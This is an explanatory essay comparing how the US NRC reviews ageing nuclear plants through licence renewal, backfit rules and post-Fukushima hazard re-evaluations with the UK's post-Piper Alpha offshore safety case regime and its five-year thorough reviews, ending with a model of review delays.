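The NRC has staff at every operating plant and reviews reports of significant events daily. It warns other operators when one plant has a problem, and prioritizes safety concerns that affect many plants. It can also change the licensing basis at any time. Without claiming that this system was perfect, the commissioners argued that a formal comparison with the full range of current requirements "would not add significantly to safety".

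Critics of the draft rule listed weaknesses at operating plants, including power oscillations in boiling water reactors, doubts about the testing of motor-operated valves, and flooding through floor drains. They also cited exemptions and grandfather clauses, which excuse older plants from newer rules. The NRC replied that its own oversight had found all the listed problems and was correcting them, and that this showed the system worked. It added that a grandfathered plant either had an equivalent solution or lacked only an enhancement that the agency did not consider necessary for older designs.

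The reply about the list is weaker than it looks, because critics working from the NRC's documents could name only problems that the NRC had found. Their list could not show how many it had missed. A better test is to compare a plant systematically with current requirements. The NRC had done this in its Systematic Evaluation Program, and by 1991 it had still not closed 22 of the 27 issues that needed correction, although it judged that none called for immediate action. The program showed that a systematic comparison finds problems that ordinary oversight has left in place. It did not show that the plants were unsafe, so the commissioners could keep their premise as long as "adequate" meant a minimum that the plants still met.

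Critics also cited stricter standards in some European countries. The commissioners answered that many of the standards were identical, that others differed without being stricter or looser, and that what mattered was whether American plants were safe enough. That is a fair answer to a complaint about particular standards, but the evidence that the plants were safe enough was again the quality of the NRC's oversight.

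### Is ageing the only new issue?

A 20-year renewal can change a decision unrelated to ageing, such as whether to raise the coastal plant's wall. If the work costs $60 million and prevents an average of $2.5 million of harm a year, it is worth doing with 30 years left on the licence (a benefit of $75 million) but not with ten ($25 million).

The NRC reviewed its old decisions in response to this objection. By October 1990 it had resolved 249 safety issues that affected groups of plants, and in 139 cases had required no changes. Its staff looked for cases where another 20 years of operation might have changed the decision and found three that needed re-examining. They confirmed the original decision in two and were already reconsidering the third for other reasons. From then on, they included the possible renewal term when they first analysed an issue. This answers much of the objection for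 issues on the NRC's list, but not for issues that nobody had raised.

In 1994 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected that the NRC was abandoning the original basis of the rule, ageing "unique" to renewal, without having learned anything new about ageing and safety. The NRC replied that it now understood ageing better, as a continuous process with no technical link to the length of a licence. The reply justifies dropping the word "unique", but it makes year 40 look less important as a moment for review, because little about the plant's ageing changes when the licence runs out, apart from the calculations that assumed 40 years.

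New estimates of floods and earthquakes raise the hardest problem for this premise. The commissioners did not deny that such estimates matter during a renewed term, but they reasoned that a flood that threatens the plant in year 41 also threatens it in year 39, so it is an issue for current oversight and not for renewal. This is consistent, but it makes the second premise depend on the first, because renewal can be limited to ageing only if oversight has already dealt with every other issue.

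The environmental review has not offered an easy way round this limit. In July 2026 a federal appeals court considered the NRC's decision not to study further how climate change might contribute to severe accidents, and held that courts must defer to such a judgement if it is reasonable (National Law Review, *Streamlined Nepa Proposed Rules Add Complexity for Near Term Reactor Developer Applicants*, 2026).

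### Does it follow that nothing else need be reopened?

The commissioners' best argument was that safety problems should not wait for a renewal application. If the coastal plant's wall is too low, the operator should deal with it now, because the plant is exposed until it does. Tying the review to renewal would also make public safety depend on a commercial decision, since a plant whose operator never asked for more time would escape the review. Repeating the work of ordinary oversight at renewal would waste the NRC staff's time.

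These are good reasons not to tie a full safety review to licence renewal, but they do not apply to a full review every ten years whether or not the operator wants to renew, as in much of Europe. The commissioners' only argument against such regular reviews was their claim that the extra discipline would add little to safety. Whether they were right depends on how well the NRC finds and acts on new information between licensing decisions, and on what it must prove before it can act.

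### The backfit rule and the burden of proof

To require a change at an existing plant, the NRC must normally satisfy the backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, by showing that the change would substantially increase protection and that this increase justifies the cost. The rule makes exceptions for changes that a plant needs in order to comply with existing requirements or to give the public adequate protection, the legal minimum. The NRC can require those changes whatever they cost.

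In the United States, uncertain evidence about a safety measure makes it harder for the regulator to act, whereas in Britain the operator has to show that it has taken every reasonably practicable measure.

In the example of the seven-metre flood, the coastal plant's operator complies with its licensing basis, so the compliance exception does not apply. To require a higher wall, NRC staff would have to show either that the plant lacks adequate protection or that the wall would be a substantial improvement that justifies its cost. Both require an estimate of how often the sea reaches seven metres, and geologists' estimates may differ by a factor of ten. Until the staff can show one or the other, the five-metre wall remains legally sufficient.

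The rule has a sound purpose. Without it, an operator could face a stream of expensive demands, each with some small benefit, and could never be sure what its licence required. The rule also makes the regulator explain its reasons. However, it leaves a gap when combined with Part 54. A renewal review excludes new hazard information because oversight is supposed to deal with it, but there the regulator has to prove that the information matters.

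### What the flood and earthquake re-evaluations found

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, where the operator had not acted on higher tsunami estimates. An NRC task force then recommended ordering operators to re-evaluate their flood and earthquake hazards and, if necessary, update the design basis and protect the plant accordingly (Recommendation 2.1). It also recommended requiring operators to confirm these hazards every ten years (Recommendation 2.2).

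The NRC carried out the first part of Recommendation 2.1 as a single exercise. In March 2012 it required every operator to re-evaluate its hazards with the methods an applicant for a new site would use. American plants therefore did go through a comparison with current practice, but only on this subject.

A discussion paper by NRC staff (2019) recorded how far the work had come by February 2019. The staff sorted 61 entries into four provisional categories. Each entry was usually a site, but they counted the two units at Nine Mile Point separately.

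| Staff's provisional category | Floods | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| No further information needed | 26 | 47 |
| More needed from the operator before a decision | 21 | 0 |
| Review still under way | 9 | 12 |
| Work deferred because of planned closure | 5 | 2 |

A critic could fairly call the flood results alarming. *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019), a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, put the share of plants facing hazards beyond their original design at roughly two-thirds. The NRC's own paper suggests a higher share for floods. Only six sites had all their re-evaluated floods within the current design basis. Even if the five entries where operators had deferred work are not counted as exceeding it, at least 50 of 61, or about four in five, had at least one kind of flood beyond the design basis.

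The group's most striking example was the Palisades plant in Michigan, where it reported that the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the level in the original design. The staff's paper gives no flood heights, so this figure cannot be checked against it, but the staff put Palisades among the 26 entries for which they needed no further information about floods. A flood beyond the design basis does not necessarily reach the safety equipment, because the ground may be high enough, the doors may hold the water back, or the operator may have time to put up barriers. Some of the excess also came from the method, because the first estimates followed guidance for new plants. The commissioners had therefore told the staff to let operators redo their analyses with more realistic assumptions.

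### From new estimates to no new orders

In *Closure Recommendation for Generic Issue 204* (2020), Ho Nieh, then the NRC's director of reactor regulation, described how the agency dealt with sites where a flood exceeded the licensing basis. Operators first considered whether they needed interim protection. Most then had to show in a shorter study, called a focused evaluation, that the plant could keep the water out or cope with its effects. Only the six sites with the most to gain from further improvements had to do a full integrated assessment.

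A panel of three NRC division directors decided whether each of the six warranted a regulatory requirement, and agreed with the staff that none needed further action. By September 2020 the NRC had concluded that no operating plant needed new regulatory action on floods. Nieh credited the programme with safety improvements at many sites but described them as voluntary.

The NRC's staff drafted a rule requiring operators to keep strategies for cooling the fuel if an extreme event cut off a plant's power and normal cooling. Under the draft, the strategies had to work in floods and earthquakes as severe as the new estimates. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement. They held that imposing it on all plants did not meet the backfit rule, and told the staff to consider any further protection plant by plant.

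The lost provision concerned emergency strategies, so it would not necessarily have led to a higher sea wall, although critics described it as a duty to protect plants against today's hazards. It would still have made many of the operators' plans legally binding. Some operators had expected the rule to make their planned changes compulsory, so they had not recorded them as formal commitments. The staff therefore had to ask the operators of 21 sites whether they still meant to carry out their plans. An operator could decline, in which case the staff would assess the effect and consider whether a backfit was justified. Even a formal commitment was less binding than a requirement, since an operator could revise it and notify the NRC.

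The re-evaluations support only part of the commissioners' 1991 argument. If the staff judged the plants' defences correctly, the plants could cope with much larger floods than their designers had assumed, which supports the claim that they were adequately safe. But ordinary oversight had not kept the flood estimates up to date. The gaps at 50 or more entries came to light because an accident in Japan led the NRC to make every operator check its estimates.

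### A continuing process instead of a ten-year duty

Recommendation 2.2 would have made the search for new information on hazards routine, on a ten-year cycle. The NRC's staff agreed with its purpose but advised against a rule. Their 2016 plan, *Recommendation 2.2*, acknowledged that the agency had no dedicated process for systematically finding such information and judging its importance in good time. The staff proposed to create one inside the NRC, arguing that it would be quicker than a ten-year cycle and less of a burden on operators, who would have to supply information only when the staff had reason to think that a change mattered. The commissioners approved the plan in May 2017.

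The staff keep a database of hazard information for each site and meet regularly with other agencies and scientific bodies to learn of new data and methods. They add new information to what they already have and assess the accumulated change, so that they don't miss a series of small increases. If the change seems significant, they refer it to the office that can demand more information or begin a backfit analysis.

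*Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, 2025) covers the staff's work since February 2024. The staff found no need for regulatory action. They examined three events: extreme rain at the Perry plant in Ohio, a storm surge from Hurricane Helene near the closed Crystal River reactor in Florida, and a small earthquake near Abilene, Texas, where a university wanted to build a research reactor. In the first two cases, either the design covered the hazard or the plant stood above it. The staff updated their review of the Abilene application to include the earthquake.

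The staff were also working through new earthquake estimates for an initial group of 13 sites in the central and eastern United States. They had issued reports for eight sites between May 2023 and November 2024 and expected to issue the other five during 2025. An operator would do this sort of work in a periodic review, but the staff could begin without waiting for a review date.

In April 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC did not use climate projections in its safety reviews and had not fully developed the new process. The NRC disagreed, saying that the safety margins in its regulations cover any plausible combination of present and future natural hazards during a plant's licensed life. It also noted that the auditors had not considered each plant's elevation or flood defences, which is a reasonable criticism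 of their map of exposed plants. But the NRC's claim about margins is general, and under a periodic review each operator would have to demonstrate it for its own site.

A report of no action is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it may mean that nothing important has changed or that the staff missed something. Operators required to review their plants every ten years would also often report that nothing needed doing, but each report would include an argument about a particular plant that the regulator and the public could examine.

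### What changed from 2024 to 2026

Recent American reforms have mostly made renewal faster and may make it less frequent. Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, gives the NRC no more than a year to decide whether an existing reactor may continue to operate. The National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) describes matching changes to contested hearings. The new rule generally puts renewals on a 12-month schedule and applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026.

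The one-year limit is a large change from recent practice. Point Beach's operator applied for the plant's second licence renewal in November 2020 and received it almost five years later. The NRC's staff issued their main safety evaluation in May 2022, 18 months after the application, and a supplement and the final environmental statement in August 2025. One year can be enough for a narrow review of ageing, especially if the NRC has seen similar ageing programmes elsewhere. A periodic safety review of the whole plant, for which the IAEA allows up to three years, would be hard to complete in that time.

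On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed longer terms for renewed licences as part of a wider reform of reactor licensing. The proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The NRC's announcement did not give the length of the new terms. Applicants could also propose alternative renewal criteria based on risk estimates and performance (Balch & Bingham, *NRC proposes changes to reactor licensing regs*, 2026). Longer terms would leave more years between renewal reviews, the only scheduled reviews that an American plant has. Alternative criteria could make those reviews more rigorous or narrow their scope, depending on which criteria the NRC accepts.

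The proposal had not become law by October 2026, and the 20-year limit on renewals still stood. The executive order had called for proposed rules within nine months and final rules within 18, or by February and November 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that the NRC published this proposal on 16 July, closed public comments on 31 August and expected to issue the final rule on 26 February 2027. In October the agency finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, which concerned test data from government demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

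Under the NRC's "sunset rule", which the agency completed in January 2026 after withdrawing part of it, some of the agency's own regulations lapse on a set date unless it extends them. The rule does not make a plant's licence expire sooner or require its operator to justify the plant again. The operator may have to show less if a regulation lapses.

At the end of 2024 the NRC published a rule that abolished fixed licence terms for most research reactors. Their operators no longer have to apply for renewal and must instead send the NRC an updated safety analysis report every five years. This is much more frequent than renewing a 20-year licence, so the NRC will have a recent description of each facility. But an operator can update the description without arguing that the facility is still safe enough, and the reactor can keep running without the NRC approving the update.

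## The offshore safety case and its five-year review

Before an oil or gas platform in British waters can start production, its operator must argue in a safety case that the platform is safe enough, and the regulator must accept the case. The operator must then review the whole case at least every five years. This is a heavier duty than American research reactor operators have, but the British regulator does not formally accept the five-year reviews.

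### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea production platform run by the American company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, staff in its gas compression module tried to restart a pump, unaware that a safety valve was missing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed this caused the gas leak that led to the first explosion, according to an MP's account in Hansard (1990). The fires that followed destroyed the platform. *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large amount of fuel in three high-pressure pipelines connected to the platform. Some 62 men escaped, mostly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping, and 167 died, most of them in the living quarters.

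The government published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990, and the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, summarised it for Parliament that day (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and staff lacked adequate training for a major emergency. Fewer of the men in the living quarters might have died if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

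The Department of Energy, then the regulator, had inspected Piper Alpha regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental for some of them. Its inspectors visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports that Cullen found the results of these visits in "striking contrast" with the evidence at his inquiry. One prosecution followed an earlier accident in which the platform's permit-to-work system broke down. This system requires workers to have a written permit for dangerous jobs, so that other crews know which equipment is out of use. The department's investigation of the 1988 disaster found that failings in the same system may have contributed to it.

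MPs disagreed about what was wrong with the inspections. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that Cullen had found their work superficial. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 (the two men were evidently counting different staff) and that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of inspection "in its own terms". Cullen wanted a well-resourced inspectorate, but he also wanted to change what it inspected. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old regime as rigid regulations that applied equally to every installation. Such rules helped an inspector check that a platform had the right valves, but were of little help in finding out whether the day shift told the night shift when a valve was missing.

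Cullen's main recommendation was that operators should carry out a comprehensive safety assessment of each installation and submit it to the regulator as a safety case. He also recommended replacing most of the detailed rules with regulations that set goals and let operators decide how to meet them. A committee under J. H. Burgoyne had already recommended goal-setting in 1980, according to Dobson, who accused the government of doing almost nothing about it. This time the government immediately accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. In April 1991 it moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator.

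### What a safety case must show

The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). It places the duties on a "duty holder", which is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig. The safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

- the operator's management system will ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
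- the operator has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- the operator has assessed how likely such accidents are and what they would do, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks.

Major accidents include fires, explosions, losses of well control and structural damage that could kill or seriously injure people. They also include any other work accident that kills or seriously injures at least five people.

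The management system became central to the safety case because of what happened on Piper Alpha. Cullen wanted the case to cover the permit-to-work system, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Piper B Reflects Piper A Safety Lessons*. An operator therefore has to explain how a crew hands over unfinished work, as well as describe the valves and pipes. It may use its own employees to audit the management system, provided they are independent enough of it to judge it objectively.

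Cullen also recommended that every installation have a temporary safe refuge, normally the living quarters, with the means for everyone to escape from it. Operators soon challenged this requirement, and its cost was a concern, according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*. Some told HSE that the idea suited large platforms like Piper Alpha but not small, unmanned or mobile installations. Barrell agreed that the right refuge depended on the installation and left operators to propose one and show that it was adequate. But he refused to drop minimum standards and leave everything to negotiation.

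### How much safety is reasonably practicable?

The regulator also expected each case to show that the operator had made risks as low as reasonably practicable. Operators often support this claim with quantified risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill.

Suppose engineers designed a platform in 2001 to last 25 years. In 2021 its operator estimates that gas will leak from one system 0.02 times a year and that one leak in ten will ignite, which gives 0.002 fires a year. If each fire kills five people on average, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. A second shutdown valve would cut this by 80%, saving 0.008 lives a year, or 0.04 over the platform's last five years. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £80,000.

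The valve costs £1.2 million, 15 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at any price above £80,000, but the British test lets an operator reject it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator that set the limit at ten times the benefit would have to buy a valve costing up to £800,000, but not this one. If it set the limit at 20 times, it would have to fit this valve. The 2015 regulations contain neither the £2 million nor the factor of ten, and the test has taken its meaning from court judgments.

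The calculation also doesn't show how many people could die in a single accident. An accident that killed 100 people once in 10,000 years would add the same 0.01 deaths a year as the small fires, although most people would consider it worse. Barrell held that managers should use such figures to compare options and rank risks, but never mechanically or in place of engineering judgement. For a refuge, the average matters less than whether the people inside would survive the worst fire the operator can foresee.

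### What acceptance means

The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating, and the owner of a mobile rig at least three months before moving it into place. Neither may operate until the regulator accepts the case. During consultation, some in the industry objected that this went further than the rules for dangerous sites on land. Barrell answered that operators on land only had to supply certain information, whereas the offshore case had to demonstrate that the installation was safe. He argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it. He added that offshore workers needed more assurance because they were isolated and a fire could spread quickly.

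By accepting a case, the regulator judges that the operator has made its argument. The operator remains responsible for the platform, as Wakeham told Parliament it always would. The regulator does not guarantee that the operator will do what the case describes. Under the 2015 regulations, an operator commits an offence if it fails to follow the procedures in its case that affect safety. It has a defence if following them would have been less safe in the circumstances and there was no time to revise the case.

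An operator has to include in its safety case only what it can reasonably be expected to know when submitting it. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a platform's condition 20 years later. If the regulator considers the proposed safety measures insufficient, it can notify the operator, which must then stop operating. Under the 2005 regulations, an operator could appeal to the government against a refusal to accept its case, but the refusal stood until the appeal was decided.

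### From three-year resubmission to a lifetime case

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators had until the end of November 1995 to obtain acceptance for existing installations, after which it was an offence to run one without an accepted case. *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says that a case lasted three years and the operator then had to resubmit it for acceptance. *UK safety reviewed* (2005), a report in the trade magazine *Offshore*, also gives a three-year interval but calls the duty a mandatory review.

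*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, which took effect in April 2006, ended the routine resubmission of safety cases. An accepted case now lasts as long as the installation. The operator must revise it when appropriate and review it thoroughly within five years of acceptance and within five years of each previous review. It must send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing the review.

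The 2015 regulations, which implemented a European directive on offshore safety in Britain, kept this arrangement. They extended the safety case to environmental damage and required the summary to include the review's results. *Revised UK Offshore Regulations*, a notice from the marine contractors' association IMCA, pointed out that the main principles had not changed. The 2005 regulations still apply in internal waters such as estuaries and sea lochs.

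Resubmission took a great deal of the regulator's time. In *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, written for HSE a year after the regime began, Hudson called assessing the cases a huge undertaking. If the North Sea still had the 217 installations that Dobson counted in 1988, a three-year cycle would have brought in about 72 complete cases a year, and much of each would have repeated what the regulator had already accepted. Offshore reported that HSE planned more inspection visits and a larger role for workers' safety representatives at the same time. Replacing resubmission with more inspection makes sense, because an inspector on the platform can ask the night shift which valves are out of service and could not learn that from a resubmitted document. A continuing duty to revise the case also gives operators less reason to let it go out of date between deadlines.

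The obvious objection is that the regulator gave up its regular power to reject the whole case. Under Cullen's proposal, as Wakeham described it in 1990, the regulator would be responsible for continuously reviewing the case. Since 2006 the operator has reviewed its own case, less often than it used to resubmit it. Barrell argued for acceptance on the grounds that it is inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. That argument seems to apply just as well five years later, when the platform is older.

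The regulator can still direct an operator to carry out a thorough review at any time, and it can direct the operator to revise the case. If it rejects the revision, it can suspend the case, which means the installation must stop operating. But it has to notice a problem before it can use these powers, whereas the old rules required every operator to make its case again whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

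### The thorough review

Regulation 23 of the 2015 regulations contains the duty, but most of the detail is in guidance. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator wrote *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) for the inspectors who enforce that duty. HSE and the government's environmental regulator act jointly on offshore oil and gas through this body.

A thorough review should give operators, workers and the regulator confidence that the safety case "continues to be fundamentally sound". Reviewers examine the basic assumptions of the case and look for changes that could shorten the installation's life or weaken its safety equipment. They also compare the installation with current standards and with industry practice for new installations. If they find reasonably practicable improvements, the operator should make them. The reviewers must confirm that the case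 is adequate and likely to remain so until the next review.

According to the guide, operators should not use the review to deal with inspectors' recent complaints, because this could distort the review's aims. Inspectors pursue those complaints separately. The review also does not replace the operator's duty to monitor its safety case and keep it up to date between reviews.

Inspectors can examine both the operator's procedure for reviews and the summary of a particular review. The table gives examples of their questions.

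| Subject | About the procedure | About the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the case | Are the methods of review suitable? | Have reviewers identified all major hazards, including new ones? |
| Reason for the review | Does the procedure cover reviews that the regulator directs or that a significant change makes necessary? | Does the operator give its reason for this review? |
| Basic assumptions | Must reviewers consider modifications, new knowledge and staffing? | Did they consider measured corrosion rates and long-standing temporary repairs? |
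| Objectivity | Does at least the team leader come from outside the group that maintains the case? | Were the people in charge independent enough? |
| Workers | Will safety representatives be able to contribute in time? | Does the summary include their contribution? |
| New rules and knowledge | Must the summary list them and their effect? | Does it do so? |

The question about workers matters because the crew may know things that are missing from the records, such as which alarms people ignore. Since 1992 the law has protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for carrying out that role.

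The review summary is much shorter than the safety case. It must record when the review began, how long it took, who carried it out and how. It should describe every resulting revision and list the new regulations, standards and knowledge that reviewers considered and the effect of each. The operator keeps a copy on the installation, where workers can compare it with what they see.

The regulator acknowledges receipt of the summary but neither assesses the review nor formally accepts it. Inspectors may examine the review, for example if the summary is poor, or they may inspect the operator's arrangements about a year before the next review is due. They then give a score of 10 (exemplary), 20 (fully compliant), 30 (broadly compliant), 40 (poor), 50 (very poor) or 60 (unacceptable). A 30 normally leads to a letter or verbal warning, a 40 or 50 to a letter or enforcement notice, and a 60 to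 a notice or prosecution. HSE inspects operators with poor scores more often and in greater depth.

The score covers only what the inspectors looked at that time, which for this subject is mainly how the operator reviews its case. An operator with an excellent procedure could score 20 even if one of its pipes was thinning and no one had measured it.

### An ageing platform

The platform with the rejected valve reaches the end of its 25-year design life in 2026, and its next thorough review is due. It still produces gas, and the operator wants to run it until 2036. HSE's *Safety cases* lists, among its advice to operators, the guidance on ageing in thorough reviews that HSE has published since 2009. The inspection guide names many of the issues reviewers should reopen at such a platform.

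The reviewers would start with the structure. In 2001 the designers estimated how much damage 25 years of waves would do to the welds in the legs. The reviewers would need a new estimate for 35 years, based on current weather statistics and the platform's present weight, since the operator has added equipment. They would also check the inspection records to see whether cracks have appeared sooner than the designers expected.

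The pipes need a similar check. Suppose a gas pipe started with a wall 12 mm thick and is safe down to 7 mm. The designers expected it to lose 0.1 mm a year, and by 2026 it has lost 2.5 mm, as predicted. But the wells have recently turned sour, meaning they produce more hydrogen sulphide, a corrosive gas. The latest measurements show a loss of 0.4 mm a year. At the old rate the pipe would have lasted until 2051, but at the new rate it will reach 7 mm in 2032.

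Good reviewers would ask for a replacement date, more frequent measurements, or both, even though the pipe will probably last until the next review in 2031. The margin disappears if corrosion speeds up from 0.4 to 0.5 mm a year, and the operator already plans to run the platform for four years after the pipe wears out.

The corrosion also affects the risk calculation. Operators commonly take leak frequencies from HSE's database, which combines leak records with data on how much equipment is in service. HSE asks operators to update the equipment data with each thorough review, because without them nobody could tell whether 20 leaks a year came from 1,000 pumps or 10,000. But these frequencies are industry averages, which may be too low for a platform with sour wells and thinning pipes.

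The shutdown valve rejected in 2021 is now reasonably practicable on the operator's own test. With ten years left instead of five, its benefit doubles to £160,000. The price is still £1.2 million, which is 7.5 times the benefit and below the operator's limit of ten. If the reviewers also double the leak frequency from 0.02 to 0.04 a year, the benefit rises to £320,000 and the price is less than four times the benefit. Nobody may notice this change unless the reviewers go back to the 2021 calculation.

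They also need to check that the safety equipment works as the case assumes. The fire calculation may assume that an emergency valve closes in 30 seconds, while test records show that it takes 60, so a fire would have more gas to burn than calculated. Somebody may have switched off an automatic shutdown during a repair two years ago and never switched it back on. Several temporary clamps on leaking pipes may have no date for a permanent repair.

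Finally, the reviewers have to consider the combined effect of the changes. New gas detectors may miss small leaks that the old ones would have caught, and after staff cuts the control-room operator may also be a member of the emergency team. The operating company may have approved both changes for good reasons, but together they mean that the alarm sounds later and one person has two jobs when it does. If the safety case assumes that everyone will reach the refuge within ten minutes, the reviewers should ask the crew to test that assumption.

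### When a change needs acceptance first

An operator can finish a thorough review, which covers the whole case, without the regulator's acceptance. A material revision usually concerns one part of the case, but the operator may not make the change until the regulator has accepted it. *Health & Safety*, from the industry's trade association, OEUK, quotes the regulator's guidance that a material change is likely to be one that alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case.

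Moving a production platform to a new location is always a material change, but drilling a new well is never one by itself. The operator must send the regulator a marked-up version of the safety case at least three months before a material change, or six weeks before if the change concerns joint work with another installation. It can make smaller revisions without the regulator's acceptance.

HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that inspectors assess only the parts of the case affected by a material change, so accepting the change does not restart the five-year period. Otherwise an operator that made one material change every four years could avoid a thorough review indefinitely. HSE is most likely to order an early review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation or the way the operator manages it.

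At the ageing platform, the review could lead to both kinds of revision. If the regulator accepted a case based on closure in 2026, ten more years of operation would change that basis, and the operator would probably need acceptance before continuing. Replacing the pipe with an identical one would probably not be material. The detectors and staff cuts are harder to classify, since each is small but together they may weaken the argument that people can reach the refuge in time. The operator first decides whether a change is material. If it decides that a change is not, the regulator may learn of it only from the summary or an inspection.

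The 2015 regulations require operators to deal with some dangers without waiting for a review or revision. If an operator's activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, stopping the activity if necessary. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking such measures.

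## Reviews on a fixed schedule and reviews set off by new information

British offshore operators must review their safety cases on a fixed schedule, but they must also act at once if the risk of a major accident rises significantly. Most regimes contain both kinds of duty. An accident at a similar plant or a higher estimate of the worst flood can trigger a review outside the schedule. The IAEA recommends scheduled reviews every ten years, but it describes routine reviews and the special reviews that follow major events as "the primary means of ensuring safety".

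### What each kind misses

New information can go unexamined between scheduled reviews, and the cut-off date lengthens the delay. If the coastal plant finishes its review in 2005 with a cut-off in 2002, the reviewers leave out a geologist's paper from 2003. Unless somebody takes it up sooner, the paper is not considered until the next review, which has a cut-off in 2012.

A triggered review could start within weeks of the paper's publication, but only if somebody decides the paper matters. Often that person works for the operator, which would have to pay for a higher wall. The decision is easy after an accident but much harder when experts dispute the estimate and the flood may not come in anyone's lifetime.

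A regulator can also recognise new information and still take years to assess it. McDuffie and Hossain (2013), in *Ten Year Reviews of Natural Phenomena Hazard (NPH) Assessments*, describe an example from the NRC. In 2005 its staff found that newer geological information might raise the estimated earthquake hazard at some plants in the central and eastern United States, and they opened a formal issue. They had no deadline for reaching a conclusion, and were still evaluating the issue and waiting for new regional estimates when the earthquake and tsunami struck Japan in March 2011. The NRC's demands to operators after Fukushima then overtook the issue.

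Slow changes may never set off a review. Suppose the coastal plant's operator treats a rise of less than half a metre in the flood estimate as insignificant, and a new study every few years adds 20 cm. After six studies the estimate has gone from 4 metres to 5.2, which is above the top of the wall, and none of the studies has set off a review. The operator could avoid this by comparing each estimate with the one in the last full analysis, much as NRC staff do for natural hazards. The third study would then set off a review. But this works only for changes of the same kind, because a 20 cm rise in the flood estimate can't be added to a smaller night shift or a pump that starts more slowly. Such accumulated changes are among the IAEA's reasons for reviewing the whole plant every ten years.

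### How long a problem waits under a schedule

Call the interval between cut-off dates T, the time from a cut-off to the decision on what to change R, and the time it takes to make the change F. A finding that appears *t* years after a cut-off waits T − *t* years for the next one. If findings arrive evenly over time, *t* is equally likely to have any value between 0 and T, so the average wait is T/2. The review and the repair follow:

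mean delay = T/2 + R + F

The delay is longest, at T + R + F, for a finding that arrives just after a cut-off, and is still R + F for one that arrives just before it.

If reviews take place every ten years, the decision comes three years after the cut-off and building work takes another three, the mean delay is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 years and the longest is 16. If reviews take place every five years, the decision takes one year and building work takes two, the mean delay is 5.5 years and the longest is eight. The table also includes two mixed cases.

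| Case | T | R | F | Mean delay (years) | Longest delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year reviews, slow decisions and repairs | 10 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| Five-year reviews, slow decisions and repairs | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Ten-year reviews, quick decisions and repairs | 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Five-year reviews, quick decisions and repairs | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 8 |

Halving the review interval alone saves 2.5 years on average, while quicker decisions and repairs save three. A government that wants shorter delays on average may therefore do better to set deadlines for decisions and repairs than to double the number of reviews. Halving the interval does more for the longest delay, which it cuts by five years. The same arithmetic applies to anything with a review date, including AI models.

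The assumption that knowledge arrives evenly is not always right. Operators may time studies to be ready for a review, and those findings wait less than T/2. But publishing a review invites outsiders to look for mistakes in it. If a critic finds one soon after the decision, which comes three years after the cut-off, the next cut-off will be about seven years away and the repair about 13.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a problem at the first opportunity. If each review catches it with probability *q*, independently of earlier reviews, the mean delay grows by T(1 − *q*)/*q*. For ten-year reviews that each have an 80% chance of catching the problem, the increase is 2.5 years.

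R can be much longer than three years. At unit 1 of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France, EDF submitted the report of its third ten-year review on 28 December 2012, and the regulator imposed its conditions on 8 October 2019, according to ASN. But EDF modifies its reactors during the long outages that accompany these reviews, so some changes come before the decision. For those changes, R and F overlap, so the formula overstates the delay.

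### A trigger that works some of the time

Now suppose that for each new finding there is a probability *p* that somebody sees its importance at once and starts a review that takes *r* years. Findings that nobody picks up wait for the schedule as before:

mean delay = *p*(*r* + F) + (1 − *p*)(T/2 + R + F)

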